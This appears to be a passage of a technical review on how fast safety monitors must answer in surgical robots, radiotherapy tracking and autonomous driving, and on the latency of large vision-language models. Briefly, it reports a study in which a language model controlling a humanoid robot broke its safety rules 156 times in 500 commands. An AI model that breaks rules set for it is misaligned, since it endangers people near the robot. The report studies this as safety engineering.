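| Retina, faster approach | 0.06 mm | 1 mm/s | 60 ms | 34 ms |

The retinal margin is about 17 times smaller than the 1-millimetre margin, but the deadlines are similar because the tool moves more slowly in retinal surgery. A model that takes half a second per answer, like the road observer of Runwal and colleagues, misses all five deadlines. Even if it never had to wait for an image, it would be fast enough for a 1-millimetre margin only if the instrument moved at less than about 2 millimetres per second, and for the retinal margin only at less than about 0.1 millimetres per second.

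Designers can give a monitor more time by widening the safety margin. If a robot must keep 5 millimetres away from a large vessel, an instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second takes 250 milliseconds to cross the margin. This works when the procedure avoids the vessel, but if the surgeon has to operate on the vessel itself, the instrument is inside the margin for most of the task and the monitor would raise alarms all the time.

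In some cases no monitor can be fast enough. One membrane that eye surgeons peel is only about 2 micrometres thick on average. At half a millimetre per second, a tool passes through it in 4 milliseconds, well before an arm like Raven II's could stop. The surgeon's hand is not steady enough either, as *Evaluation of an Active Disturbance Rejection Controller for Ophthalmic Robots* puts surgeons' tremor at more than 150 micrometres. At this scale the robot has to prevent the error by filtering out the tremor and limiting speed, because an alarm would come too late.

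### Predicting force on the eye

Distance is a poor measure of danger when the instrument is already touching the patient. In retinal surgery, tools enter the eye through a small opening in the sclera, the white outer wall, and press on the opening's edge throughout the operation, so the danger is that they press too hard.

He, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Preliminary study of an RNN-based active interventional robotic system (AIRS)*, built a monitor that acts before the force becomes too high. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together, and optical fibres in its shaft measure the force on the sclera and how deep the tool is. A small recurrent network (a neural network that processes measurements in sequence) uses these readings and the robot's recent velocities to predict whether the force will exceed 60 millinewtons within the next 200 milliseconds. If so, the robot moves the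 tool to reduce the force until the network predicts a safe force again.

Prediction gives the monitor a head start, but computing uses up part of it:

usable lead = prediction horizon − inference time

With a horizon of 200 milliseconds and an inference time of about 10, the robot has at most 190 milliseconds to act. The researchers also tried a larger network that took 26 milliseconds. At a horizon of 100 milliseconds, it was slightly more accurate than the smaller one (89% against 87%) but left 74 milliseconds to act instead of 90. It was also too slow for the predictor's rate of 100 predictions a second. The researchers chose the smaller network and the 200-millisecond horizon, which lowered accuracy to 85%.

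Predicting further ahead gives more time to respond, but the surgeon's next movement becomes harder to foresee. Any small predictor involves this tradeoff, here on a scale of milliseconds. A model that takes half a second to run would have to predict the force more than half a second ahead to give any warning at all.

The deadline also depends on the force limit, which differs between studies. He and colleagues took their limit of 60 millinewtons from their group's earlier work. A later study of the same type of robot, *Cooperative vs. Teleoperation Control of the Steady Hand Eye Robot* (2023), uses a safety threshold of 120 millinewtons. If the force rises steadily from zero, the tool takes twice as long to reach the higher limit.

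### Following a moving tumour

Robotic radiotherapy has the most explicit latency figure. A radiotherapy machine shapes its beam with a multileaf collimator, a set of movable metal leaves that block part of the radiation. A tumour moves as the patient breathes or the bladder fills, so some machines shift the leaves to follow it. Clinics first treated patients this way in 2013, according to *The Safe Clinical Implementation of MLC Tracking in Radiotherapy* (2020), a guideline from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine.

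Under the guideline, the total delay from taking an image to the mechanical response should ideally stay below 500 milliseconds. Haraldsson, Pommer and colleagues (2026) checked a commercial machine at a Swedish hospital against this guideline in *Commissioning and clinical implementation of an MLC tracking system*. Their single measurement showed a delay of about 630 milliseconds, which exceeds the guideline's ideal but is well within the manufacturer's tolerance of 1.5 seconds.

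Both limits correspond to small movements of the target. The researchers tested with prostate movements of 1 to 3 millimetres per second. At those speeds the target moves 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres in 500 milliseconds, 0.6 to 1.9 in 630 milliseconds and 1.5 to 4.5 in 1.5 seconds. The hospital irradiates an extra 7 millimetres around the prostate to allow for such errors, so even a 4.5-millimetre movement stays within the margin. Doctors hope tracking will let them shrink that margin to spare healthy tissue, which would shorten the deadline.

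The wait for an image can be much longer than the delay itself, and a faster computer would not shorten it. The machine takes up to six X-ray images per rotation, and in the hospital's plans a rotation took about 18 to 28 seconds, so a new image came every three to five seconds on average. For the prostate, the machine moves the beam to the last measured position. A target that kept moving at 3 millimetres per second would travel 9 millimetres during a three-second wait.

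Lung tumours move with every breath, so their position must be measured more often. *Continuous tracking of lung tumor motion at 3.3 Hz or faster* derives the rate from more than 6,000 minutes of tracking data. An image every 0.3 seconds was enough to detect displacements of more than 3 millimetres with at least 95% sensitivity in at least 95% of patients, but one every 0.4 seconds was not. The Swedish hospital's machine takes X-rays far less often, so it also follows the patient's chest with infrared light, estimates the tumour's position from the breathing, and predicts slightly ahead to make up for its own delay.

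Magnetic resonance imaging shows soft tissue better than X-rays but can take longer. In *First experimental demonstration of magnetic resonance-guided multileaf collimator tracking*, the delay between imaging and a usable target position was 6.3 seconds with full three-dimensional images and 0.6 seconds with a reduced form. The collimator leaves needed about 0.1 seconds. *A hybrid 2D/4D‐MRI methodology using simultaneous multislice imaging for radiotherapy guidance* adds the times for imaging, processing and leaf movement to get the minimum delay, then adds half the time of one image to get the average. A safety calculation would have to add the full time of one image instead of half.

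All these limits apply to controlling the beam. The monitor has a separate function, which is to pause the treatment when the target is too far from its planned position or the position estimate becomes too uncertain. Its deadline is looser because the harm builds up with the dose. Treatments in the hospital's tests lasted between two and a half and eight and a half minutes, so a beam that misses for one second is off target for less than 1% of the treatment. The machine can therefore wait a set time before it pauses, so that a brief movement need not interrupt the treatment. A one-second wait for confirmation, like the one in Uber's car, does little damage here.

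### When stopping is not safe

Pausing a radiotherapy beam is close to an ideal fallback. The radiation stops at once, the patient can wait, and the staff can deliver the rest of the dose later. A false alarm delays treatment but injures nobody.

Raven II also stops by default. While the robot is working, its software sends a regular signal to a separate safety controller. When the software detects an unsafe command, it stops sending the signal, and the controller puts the robot into an emergency stop. The signal also ends if the software crashes, with the same result. A designer could likewise stop the robot whenever a monitor's answer is late, provided that stopping is safe and late answers are rare.

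Stopping a robot during surgery may not be safe. Alemzadeh and colleagues count an unwanted halt mid-operation among the harms an attacker can cause, and a monitor that halts the robot by mistake does the same harm. Instead of halting the robot, they propose rejecting the bad command and keeping the arm in its last safe state, so the surgeon can continue as soon as the commands are normal again.

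Holding still is a good response when the instrument is in free space or has a secure grip on tissue that is not moving. When an organ moves with the patient's breathing, a rigid arm that grips it may pull harder with each breath. The eye poses a similar problem because the tool passes through its wall, so the robot built by He and colleagues moves to relieve the force. But the same movement could be harmful a minute later. To treat a blocked retinal vein, the surgeon holds a fine needle steady inside it for up to two minutes while a drug flows in. Backing away during that time could tear the vein or pull the needle out.

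Stopping the robot is even worse during bleeding, because it may be holding the instrument the surgeon needs to close the vessel. The safe fallback is then to keep operating the robot under the surgeon's control or let the team take over by hand.

The monitor's latency budget depends on the fallback. Suppose a fault causes harm after 1.7 seconds. If holding still is safe and takes 26 milliseconds, the monitor has almost the whole 1.7 seconds, enough to run a half-second model three times. If the only safe response is a handover that takes two seconds, the budget is negative, and the monitor would have to predict the fault. The monitor also has to identify the phase of the operation, since the right fallback may change from one step to the next. A large model could do this more slowly in the background, well before any alarm.

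### The surgeon as the fallback

Most surgical robots copy the movements of a surgeon at a console, who watches the video and can react when something goes wrong. On the Raven II, the brakes engage when the surgeon lifts a foot off the pedal, but the surgeon has to notice the problem first.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a surgeon takes roughly a hundred times as long to make a correction as the arm takes to respond. The arm responds in 9 to 26 milliseconds, so the surgeon needs about one to two and a half seconds. On Raven II, the warning measured before a dropped block came 11 to 14 seconds ahead, which is enough time for a correction. The 1.7 seconds measured before a jump may or may not be enough. A warning of 57 milliseconds is too short for a surgeon to act on, so only an automatic fallback can work.

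*Toward Safe Retinal Microsurgery* (2019) supports this with a comparison in which 14 people, four of them surgeons, traced vessels in an artificial eye with a robot's help. Undesired events made up 38.4% of the results when a sound warned participants of excessive force, 26.2% when they could feel the force through the robot, and about 2.5% when the robot predicted the force and moved by itself. Some of that gain probably comes from prediction rather than from removing the human reaction, so the study does not isolate the effect of waiting for a person to react.

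The surgeon cannot catch every fault either. A fault that moves the arm is visible on the video, but if only the reported joint positions are wrong, the surgeon may notice nothing because the arm has not moved. An autonomous robot that relies on those positions would move the arm to correct an error that does not exist. Nobody would be at the console to stop it, so automatic monitoring becomes more important as robots become more independent.

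Remote surgery delays the surgeon's reaction, but the instrument still has to stop just as quickly to avoid harming tissue. Suppose the network adds 100 milliseconds in each direction. The surgeon sees a slip 0.1 seconds late, and the correction takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the robot. An instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second travels an extra 4 millimetres in those 0.2 seconds, four times the margin in the soft-tissue example. A monitor on the surgeon's side or in a distant data centre would have the same delay if it had to send the stop command back. A monitor beside the patient avoids the delay, but its model has to run on a computer that fits in the operating theatre.

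## Typical, slowest and guaranteed latency

A latency budget applies to every answer a monitor gives, but papers often summarize a model's speed with one typical figure. A monitor whose average latency is well within its budget can still exceed it several times a minute. Whether the argument's second premise holds, that a large model answers too late, therefore depends partly on which latency one compares with the deadline.

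### A thousand timings

In this invented example, a monitor must answer ten times a second, within 100 milliseconds each time, and an engineer times 1,000 of its answers.

| Latency | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| 40 ms | 900 |
| 60 ms | 60 |
| 90 ms | 30 |
| 150 ms | 8 |
| 400 ms | 2 |

The median latency, the middle value when the timings are sorted, is 40 milliseconds, and the mean is 44. The 95th percentile (p95), the latency that 95% of the answers do not exceed, is 60 milliseconds, and the 99th (p99) is 90. All four figures are within the deadline, even though ten answers were late. Of the usual figures, only p99.9, at 400 milliseconds, exceeds the deadline.

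Jitter is the variation in latency from one answer to the next. In this list, the slowest answers take 360 milliseconds longer than the fastest. A constant delay is easier to handle than a varying one. The Swedish hospital's radiotherapy machine, for instance, can use prediction to compensate for its delay only if the delay is about the same each time.

Ten late answers in 1,000 may sound acceptable, but at ten queries a second the monitor handles 36,000 an hour:

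misses per hour = 36,000 × probability of a miss per query

For a monitor that runs ten times a second, a 1% probability of missing the deadline means 360 misses an hour, or one every ten seconds. At 0.1% there are 36 an hour, and at one in a million there is one in about 28 hours. If a model's p95 latency equals the deadline, it can be late 1,800 times an hour.

Missed deadlines also cluster. If the monitor handles one query at a time, a 400-millisecond answer blocks the next three queries, and the car gets no new verdict for nearly half a second.

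### From measurements to a guarantee

The worst-case execution time is a limit that a computation never exceeds on given hardware. The slowest measured time may be below that limit, because a later answer may be slower. Even if all 1,000 answers had been on time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a missed deadline would still be about 0.3%, or 108 misses an hour. Showing with the same confidence that the monitor misses less than once in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of testing without a miss.

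*Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) describes a simulated driving coach that queries a Llama 3 language model every 100 milliseconds to decide whether to warn the driver or to act. The researchers timed each of three model sizes 300 times on a workstation and used its slowest time as its deadline: 186 milliseconds for the model with one billion parameters, 250 for eight billion and 613 for 70 billion. In operation, the coach still missed some deadlines.

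Some missed deadlines were to be expected. Even under constant conditions, a new query takes longer than the slowest of 300 earlier ones about once in 301 tries, or about 120 times an hour at ten queries a second. Conditions also changed, because the surrounding program added overhead, the queries came in quick succession, and inference took longer when the driver's behaviour and the car's speed were changing, which is when a coach matters most. The smallest model had the shortest deadline, but it failed to stop the car at a stop sign.

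A true bound requires analysing the program and the processor together. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025) describes this as extremely difficult on today's multi-core processors. It instead estimates a probabilistic worst case, a time that the program exceeds with no more than a stated probability, which is enough for a soft requirement. Chebyshev's inequality gives such a time whatever the shape of the distribution, because at most 1/k² of values lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. The result is very pessimistic. The invented list has a standard deviation of about 21 milliseconds, so for a probability of one in a million the limit is 1,000 times that, or 21 seconds, for a monitor that usually takes 40 milliseconds. The paper modifies the inequality to tighten the limit.

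Some researchers do calculate strict bounds for neural networks. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) calculates a worst-case time for each layer of an image-recognition network, then distributes the layers over four processor cores. However, the analysis tool does not support the processor the researchers were using, so they calculated the bounds for a different chip and could not compare them with measured times. *MultiVic* (2025) instead presents a processor designed so that engineers can add up the worst-case times of its parts. Main memory is the only part whose timing still varies. So far, guarantees are feasible mainly for fixed networks on simple or purpose-built chips, which are very different from a language model on a graphics processor.

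### Shared memory, scheduling and heat

In many small computers for robots, the graphics processor and the main processor share one memory. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured the effect of this sharing on Nvidia's DGX Spark. When a language model ran on the graphics processor, tasks on the main processor, such as mapping obstacles and estimating distances from two cameras, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The same tasks did not slow down on a server whose graphics processor has its own memory.

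Pausing the language model whenever one of these tasks is active still left a miss rate of 84.8%, because the pause begins only after the current pass through the model. A pass takes about 70 milliseconds for one piece of text and 285 for one image, while the tasks have deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds. Zhang and Ma instead divide each pass into groups of layers and release only as much work as the other tasks can tolerate, which kept misses below their limit of 2%. That limit is soft, since it allows 720 misses an hour at ten jobs a second. A large monitor can therefore make a car's existing safety functions late, even if they never use its answers.

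The DGX Spark also lowers its clock speed as it heats up, by rules that software cannot inspect. A short test on a cool machine can therefore show lower latencies than an hour of driving would.

Competition for processor time has a similar effect. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that execution times on a small embedded board roughly doubled once the number of processes exceeded half the number of processor cores.

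Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran a small image classifier on such a board with a limit of 100 milliseconds per answer, as a medical device might have. On the main processor, with nothing else running, the mean latency was 14.5 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 18.6. At 25% processor load, the mean rose to 33 milliseconds, still well under the limit, but the 99th percentile rose to 111. With processor, memory, wireless and disk all busy, the mean was 104 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 165. The classifier's answers did not change, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the delay.

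On the graphics processor, the same classifier stayed below 11 milliseconds throughout. The two versions also differed in software and numerical precision, so the chip may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits Zhang and Ma's finding that performance held steady on the graphics processor and worsened on the main processor. Small networks have another advantage. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) found no interference between parallel copies of ResNet18, which is too small to use up the resources the copies share.

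### Answers of unknown length

An image classifier does essentially the same calculation for every image, but a language model needs another pass for each token (a piece of its answer) and stops when it selects a token that marks the end. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) points out that nobody knows the answer's length until then. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that answer lengths for real requests are heavy-tailed, meaning extremely long answers are much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

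*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports latencies measured on a test van's computer. DriveVA, a driving model, had a median of 947 milliseconds and a p95 of 949. Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out reasoning whose length depends on the image, varied more, with a median of 1,337 milliseconds and a p95 of 2,289.

A designer can limit the length of a model's output. The driving coach stops after 30 tokens and puts its verdict before its explanation, so an answer that is cut off still contains the verdict. *TimelyLLM* (2024), a system for robots, limits the length of each segment of output and estimates the worst-case time by dividing the remaining tokens by the recent generation speed. This estimate is not a guarantee, because generation can slow down when another program starts.

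Models that run in a distant data centre add network delays and time spent in the provider's queues. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 30 requests each, using Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns spoken requests into vehicle commands. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, took 17.5 seconds on average and 103 seconds at worst. The other three were much faster, even with speech recognition included. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 1.8 seconds with a maximum of 4.6, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 with a maximum of 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.7 with a maximum of 5.2.

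GPT-3.5 Turbo was clearly the fastest on average, but its slowest answer took slightly longer than GPT-5.2's. Thirty requests are too few to establish any model's tail latency. The figures also omit Gemini 3 Pro Preview, probably the slowest model, because its test took too long and was abandoned.

In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) collected far more timings. They had language models choose a humanoid robot's actions under five safety rules, in sessions of 100 typed commands with simulated sensor readings. One rule forbids any movement after the camera disconnects, with a 500-millisecond window that already allows for network delay. The times below cover a whole command, including the model's requests for sensor data.

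| Model | Median | p95 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, cloud | 4.4 s | 13.0 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, cloud | 4.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cloud | 5.9 s | 8.5 s |
| Qwen3 8B, local | 1.26 s | 1.66 s |

The three cloud models rank in opposite orders by median and p95 latency, so the one with the lowest median has the highest p95.

The local model's median latency is only 2.5 times the window, and its p95 is close to its median because no network is involved. The paper describes even the fastest model as an order of magnitude slower than the window, but that is about right only for the cloud models. On speed alone, a somewhat faster local model could meet the window. But Qwen3 broke the safety rules 156 times in 500 commands, while Gemini never did in the same condition.

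Latency can also grow during use, so a test of only the first few commands can miss the increase. In one earlier run, Claude had to reprocess the whole conversation for every command, and the typical time per command rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late in it.

### Late plans in simulated driving

Huang, Wan and colleagues tested how a simulated car drives when its plans arrive late. They ran published driving models in the CARLA driving simulator, on five routes in each of three towns, and set a deadline for every plan. Whenever a plan was late, the car repeated its last steering, throttle and brake command until a new plan arrived.

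SimLingo, one of the leading models on these routes, needs about 600 milliseconds on an idle graphics card. A deadline of 500 milliseconds had a drastic effect:

| Town | Routes with a collision, no deadline | Routes with a collision, 500 ms deadline | Route length covered with the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 13, clear | 0% | 80% | 48% |
| Town 3, clear | 7% | 80% | 48% |
| Town 12, fog | 27% | 90% | 58% |

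Each percentage comes from only 10 to 15 runs, but the differences are too large to be noise. With a deadline of 200 milliseconds, SimLingo never moved and so hit nothing, which shows that a collision count alone is a misleading measure of safety. ORION, which takes about a second per plan, missed all 36,000 of its deadlines and never left the start, although it completed 97% of the route without a deadline. TCP, an older and smaller model that takes 63 milliseconds, completed as much of its routes under both deadlines as it did without one.

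In a second experiment, the researchers froze the camera image in random bursts of up to 1 or 3 seconds. The models kept planning on time and still received the car's current speed and position. SimLingo had no collisions, and the other models had only a few more than before. VAD's share of routes with a collision, for example, rose from 27% to 30%.

A plan is a path on the road. If it comes from an old image, it may be slightly out of date, but the controller uses the car's current position to steer back towards the path. A steering command contains no path to steer back to, so when the car repeats a wrong command, its position error grows with the square of time. If the command is wrong by 1 m/s² of acceleration, the car is 12.5 centimetres out of place after half a second and 2 metres after two seconds.

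This does not make a slow model safe. The frozen images came in bursts, and new plans kept arriving. When SimLingo's controller received old plans, the car collided on every route and covered only 7% of the distance. The controller treated each plan as starting at the car's current position, but the first points of an old plan were already behind the car. A system can use old plans only if its controller accounts for their age.

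Further training on local data does not solve the problem either. It barely changed one model's speed and made another 13% slower, because the parts it added required extra computation.

### From the laboratory to the van

The researchers repeated the measurements on a full-size electric van. The van uses fresh position data to follow each plan and allows 1.2 seconds for a new one. It has the same type of graphics card as their laboratory, but its timings were longer. WAM-Flow, which had a median of 781 milliseconds in the laboratory, took 900 milliseconds on the van's computer with nothing else running and 2,657 milliseconds with the van's standard software running. Most of the slowdown came from three display tools.

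Inference is also only part of the delay. LTF, a small driving model, needed 0.06 seconds for inference, but the 95th-percentile delay from camera exposure to finished plan was 0.81 seconds, mostly because the images were slow to arrive. A faster model would barely have shortened that delay. Five of six models had a median inference time within the 1.2-second deadline, but only three had a 95th-percentile total delay within it.

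Those three completed 14 of 15 trips on a 143-metre route at walking to jogging pace, with a safety driver on board. Two that missed the deadline completed none of ten trips, but one had missed it by only 4 milliseconds, so its failures must have another cause. Deliberately delaying LTF's plans gave cleaner evidence. The van completed all its trips with an added delay of half a second or one second, although the longer delay made the steering jerky. With two seconds added, the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

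All of these models drive the car, so their collision rates do not apply to monitors, but the same method of measuring latency does. For a monitor, that means measuring from camera exposure to alarm, on the vehicle's own computer with its normal software running, and reporting a high percentile.

The distinction between old images and old commands also applies, by analogy, to a monitor's verdicts. If a monitor is late and the car keeps relying on its last verdict of "safe", the car is in effect repeating an old command. Fresh speed and position data cannot correct that verdict if a child has stepped into the road since. A verdict that includes a location, such as a stopped school bus 60 metres ahead, stays useful for longer because the car can subtract the distance it has driven. Monitors should therefore report what they detected, where and when, not only whether the scene was safe.

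### Scoring answers when they arrive

An ordinary test compares a model's answer with the image it was given, regardless of how long the model took. Streaming perception compares the answer with the world at the moment the answer arrives. Suppose a model takes half a second to locate a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second. Even if its answer matches the image perfectly, the pedestrian has moved 75 centimetres by then, and a car travelling at 50 km/h is 7 metres closer.

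For video models that comment on events, *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026) uses human judgement to define an interval around each event in which a response counts. It then scores timing and content together. Too many responses lower the precision, and too few lower the recall. Timing and content both need to be scored because a monitor that raises the alarm constantly is never late. In a comparison in *Foresight* (2026), the QueryStream system gave 2.75 responses per event, which improved its timing score, but most of the responses were wrong.

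*SlackDrive* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to driving models, giving a plan points only if it is ready before a deadline. With a limit of 180 milliseconds, a model that took 226 milliseconds received no credit for avoiding collisions. The paper's method checks how long recent answers took and, if the computer is busy, does less computing for the next one. With a limit of 130 milliseconds, it scored 77, compared with 63 for the best fixed setting.

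The same rule would suit monitors. If a monitor flags 95 of 100 hazards but 15 of those alarms come after the latency budget has run out, its recall drops from 95% to 80% once late alarms are counted as misses.

### Treating silence as an alarm

Since nobody can guarantee that a large model will always answer in time, the system needs a safe fallback for when it does not. A watchdog timer counts down independently of the monitor, resets after each valid answer, and starts the fallback if it reaches zero. Raven II's safety controller works this way. The driving coach has a deadline handler that can brake or pull over, and the test van stops if no new plan arrives for a set time.

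A watchdog also handles cases where the model never finishes its answer. When the camera was off and a person was near, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the humanoid's stop function hundreds of times in a row without finishing its answer. Bajrami and colleagues then limited it to 20 calls per command, and it reached that limit on 21 later commands. They conclude that such a robot needs a watchdog outside the language model.

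The watchdog timer should reset only when it receives an answer based on a new image. Otherwise, a frozen program that repeats its last "safe" answer would keep resetting it. The timer also can't detect an answer that is on time but wrong.

A shorter time limit reduces missed deadlines but causes more false alarms. With the 1,000 invented timings, a limit of 100 milliseconds would start the fallback 360 times an hour without any hazard. A limit of 500 milliseconds would cause no false alarms, and it is within the 1.3 seconds available for the pallet 40 metres ahead at 50 km/h. For the obstacle 90 metres ahead at 100 km/h, only a quarter of a second is available. Even if the limit could be that long, the two slowest answers in every 1,000 would make the car brake unnecessarily 72 times an hour.

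## How long large models take to answer

A vision-language model answers in two phases, called prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the images and the written question together in a single pass. It then generates the answer during decoding, with another pass for each token. The two phases are slow for different reasons, so a change that speeds up one may do little for the other.

While the model reads, arithmetic is the limit. Thousands of tokens go through at once, and each weight (parameter) that the chip fetches from memory serves all of them. While it writes, each pass handles a single token, and the chip still has to fetch nearly all the weights for it. The arithmetic units then spend most of their time waiting for memory, which gives a simple estimate:

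time per token ≈ bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

### An estimate for an in-vehicle computer

A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces this to 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Thor, a chip that Nvidia sells for cars and robots, can read about 273 gigabytes per second from its memory. The chip must read all the weights to generate each token, so a token takes at least 14 / 273 = 0.051 seconds at 16 bits and 0.013 seconds at 4 bits.

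Reading the input takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Assuming the images and question total 3,000 tokens and the chip sustains 100 trillion operations per second, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 2 × 7 billion × 3,000 / 100 trillion = 0.42 seconds to read them. The last two columns of the table include this time.

| Weights | Size | Time per token | One-word verdict (3 tokens) | Explanation (100 tokens) |
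|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 14 GB | 51 ms | 0.57 s | 5.5 s |
| 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 13 ms | 0.46 s | 1.7 s |

Quantisation cuts the time for an explanation by more than two thirds but the time for a verdict by only a fifth, because most of the time for a verdict is spent reading the input. At 50 km/h, the pallet 40 metres ahead leaves the monitor about 1.3 seconds, which is enough only for the verdicts. At 100 km/h, the obstacle 90 metres ahead leaves a quarter of a second, too little for anything in the table. The school bus that comes into view 100 metres ahead leaves about 4.4 seconds, enough for the 4-bit explanation as well as the verdicts.

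A monitor can raise the alarm as soon as it has the verdict and write the explanation afterwards. But some models decide better if they reason first, and every token of that reasoning delays the alarm.

The estimated writing time is a lower limit, since software adds overhead and other programs use the same memory. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with ten billion parameters, on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card that reads about 1,800 gigabytes per second. At 16 bits per parameter, the estimate is 11 milliseconds per token, or somewhat less because the part of the model that plots the car's path isn't used to write text. They measured 17.7 milliseconds per token, and 11.2 after reducing the software overhead.

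### Adding the network

A model in a data centre runs on faster chips, but its answer has further to travel:

answer time = upload + network round trip + queue at the provider + inference

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4AD*, measured how long GPT-4 took to respond to passengers in a Lexus with a 4G connection. Passengers said things like "I'm really in a hurry now", and GPT-4 adjusted the car's driving style. The whole reply took about 1.2 to 1.8 seconds on average, including a network round trip of 200 to 400 milliseconds, roughly a fifth of the total. The researchers considered that fast enough for changing the driving style but unsuitable for emergency braking.

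GPT-4 is long out of date, but the network delay does not depend on the model. A 300-millisecond round trip exceeds the 250 milliseconds available at 100 km/h, even if inference takes no time, and a car without coverage gets no answer. Images also take longer to send than the text requests used in the Lexus. Five 200-kilobyte images total 8 megabits, which takes 0.8 seconds to send over an uplink of 10 megabits per second.

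Cui and colleagues later ran an 8-billion-parameter VLM, quantised to 4 bits, in the car. In their acceleration test, the model took 1.98 seconds per answer, compared with 5.82 seconds for GPT-4o in the cloud.

### Frontier models choosing a manoeuvre

Much stronger models have appeared since, but they still take seconds to make this kind of decision. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a safety layer around existing driving models. A rule-based check tests each path the driving model proposes for problems such as collisions or leaving the road. If no path passes, a VLM looks at the front-camera images and chooses one of 15 predefined manoeuvres, such as braking, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The software then computes an exact path for the manoeuvre and checks it against the same rules.

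To measure latency, the researchers saved 20 of these recovery decisions, each with two camera images, and sent them to three models:

| Model | Where it ran | Median | p95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | cloud | 4.36 s | 6.82 s |
| Opus 5 | cloud | 4.69 s | 6.39 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | local graphics card | 8.89 s | 9.68 s |

With only 20 requests per model, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two slowest answers. GPT-6 Astra again had the lower median and Opus 5 the lower 95th percentile, so the ranking depends on which of the two measures is used, as it did for the cloud models that controlled the humanoid robot.

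The local model was the slowest even though its requests never crossed a network. It ran at 16 bits on a shared card, and some of its layers used a slow standard implementation because the faster one was not installed, so its time is a poor guide to how fast a nine-billion-parameter model could be. The cloud models already ran with little or no reasoning before the answer. All three models had to write a structured list of up to five candidate manoeuvres with probabilities and reasons, and a one-word verdict should take less time.

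The rule-based check took 12 milliseconds for one path (31 at the 95th percentile), less than 1/300 of the fastest VLM's time. However, it relies on a separate detector to find the objects around the car. Each detector run took a median of 304 milliseconds (939 at the 95th percentile) on the shared cards, so a monitor built on these rules would take longer than 12 milliseconds to respond.

The software rarely calls the VLM. Over 12 simulated routes with about 12,300 control steps, it made 60 recovery requests, 17 checks of stop signs and 7 checks of whether the scene needed an intervention, or about one call every 146 steps. On these routes, the stop-sign and intervention checks took a median of 2.95 seconds, compared with 4.18 seconds for the recovery requests.

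In simulation, the safety layer raised the share of routes that one driving model completed successfully from 63% to 83%. But the simulator paused while a recovery request was pending. GPT-6 Astra needed 4.36 seconds to answer, and a real car at 50 km/h travels 61 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its gains do not demonstrate protection during such a delay, and suggests smaller or distilled models to shorten it. The delay does no harm if the car has already stopped behind an obstruction, which is where many of these manoeuvres make sense.

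### How far optimisation goes

The original Alpamayo model takes 717 milliseconds per answer on the workstation card. Li and colleagues cut this to 151 milliseconds by treating each stage of the computation separately.

The model receives four frames from each of four cameras. When a new frame arrives, the model has already processed the other three, so FlashDrive reuses their stored results and processes only the new one. Together with the leaner software, this cut the time for encoding and reading the images from 252 to 72 milliseconds. The stored results are slightly wrong in their new context, and without further training the error of the predicted path rose by 0.2 to 0.3 metres. Retraining only the part of the model that predicts the path removed nearly all of this increase.

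To speed up writing, a small draft model proposes eight tokens at once and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking eight tokens takes little longer than writing one, because fetching the weights is the slow part. The large model accepts an average of 5.6 tokens per pass, which reduces the time per token to about 4 milliseconds. The memory estimate then applies to each pass rather than each token. The method works well here because the model's reasoning is only about 16 tokens long and follows a template. Free-form explanations would probably gain less.

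Plotting the path takes eight steps, and FlashDrive skips four that change little. Quantising the language part's weights to 4 bits and its intermediate values to 8 bits saves another 25 milliseconds. A monitor would not need to plot the path, and without that stage the model would take about 105 milliseconds.

Driving performance barely worsened. The average error of the best of six predicted paths rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres. In 100 simulated clips, the rate of driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51 and the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, though the fall in collisions could be chance with so few clips.

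These speeds come from a large workstation card, though. On Jetson Thor, the robot version of the chip in the estimate, the same optimisations cut the time from 3.77 seconds to 0.94. Optimised FlashDrive takes about six times as long there as on the workstation card, close to the ratio of the two memory bandwidths. Planning often requires several candidate paths, and generating six takes 1.5 seconds on Thor.

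### Fast answers and slow alarms

VLAlert uses dashcam video to warn human drivers of danger. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) built it on a smaller model, a VLM with four billion parameters, and report in *Observe Before You Alert* that each update takes about 180 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card.

The researchers train the model to write a short description of the danger for each of eight frames, roughly 100 tokens in total. With 16-bit weights, this card needs at least 4.5 milliseconds per token, or about 0.45 seconds for the full output. The reported time is shorter, which would require compressed weights, several tokens per pass, or a measurement that leaves out part of the writing.

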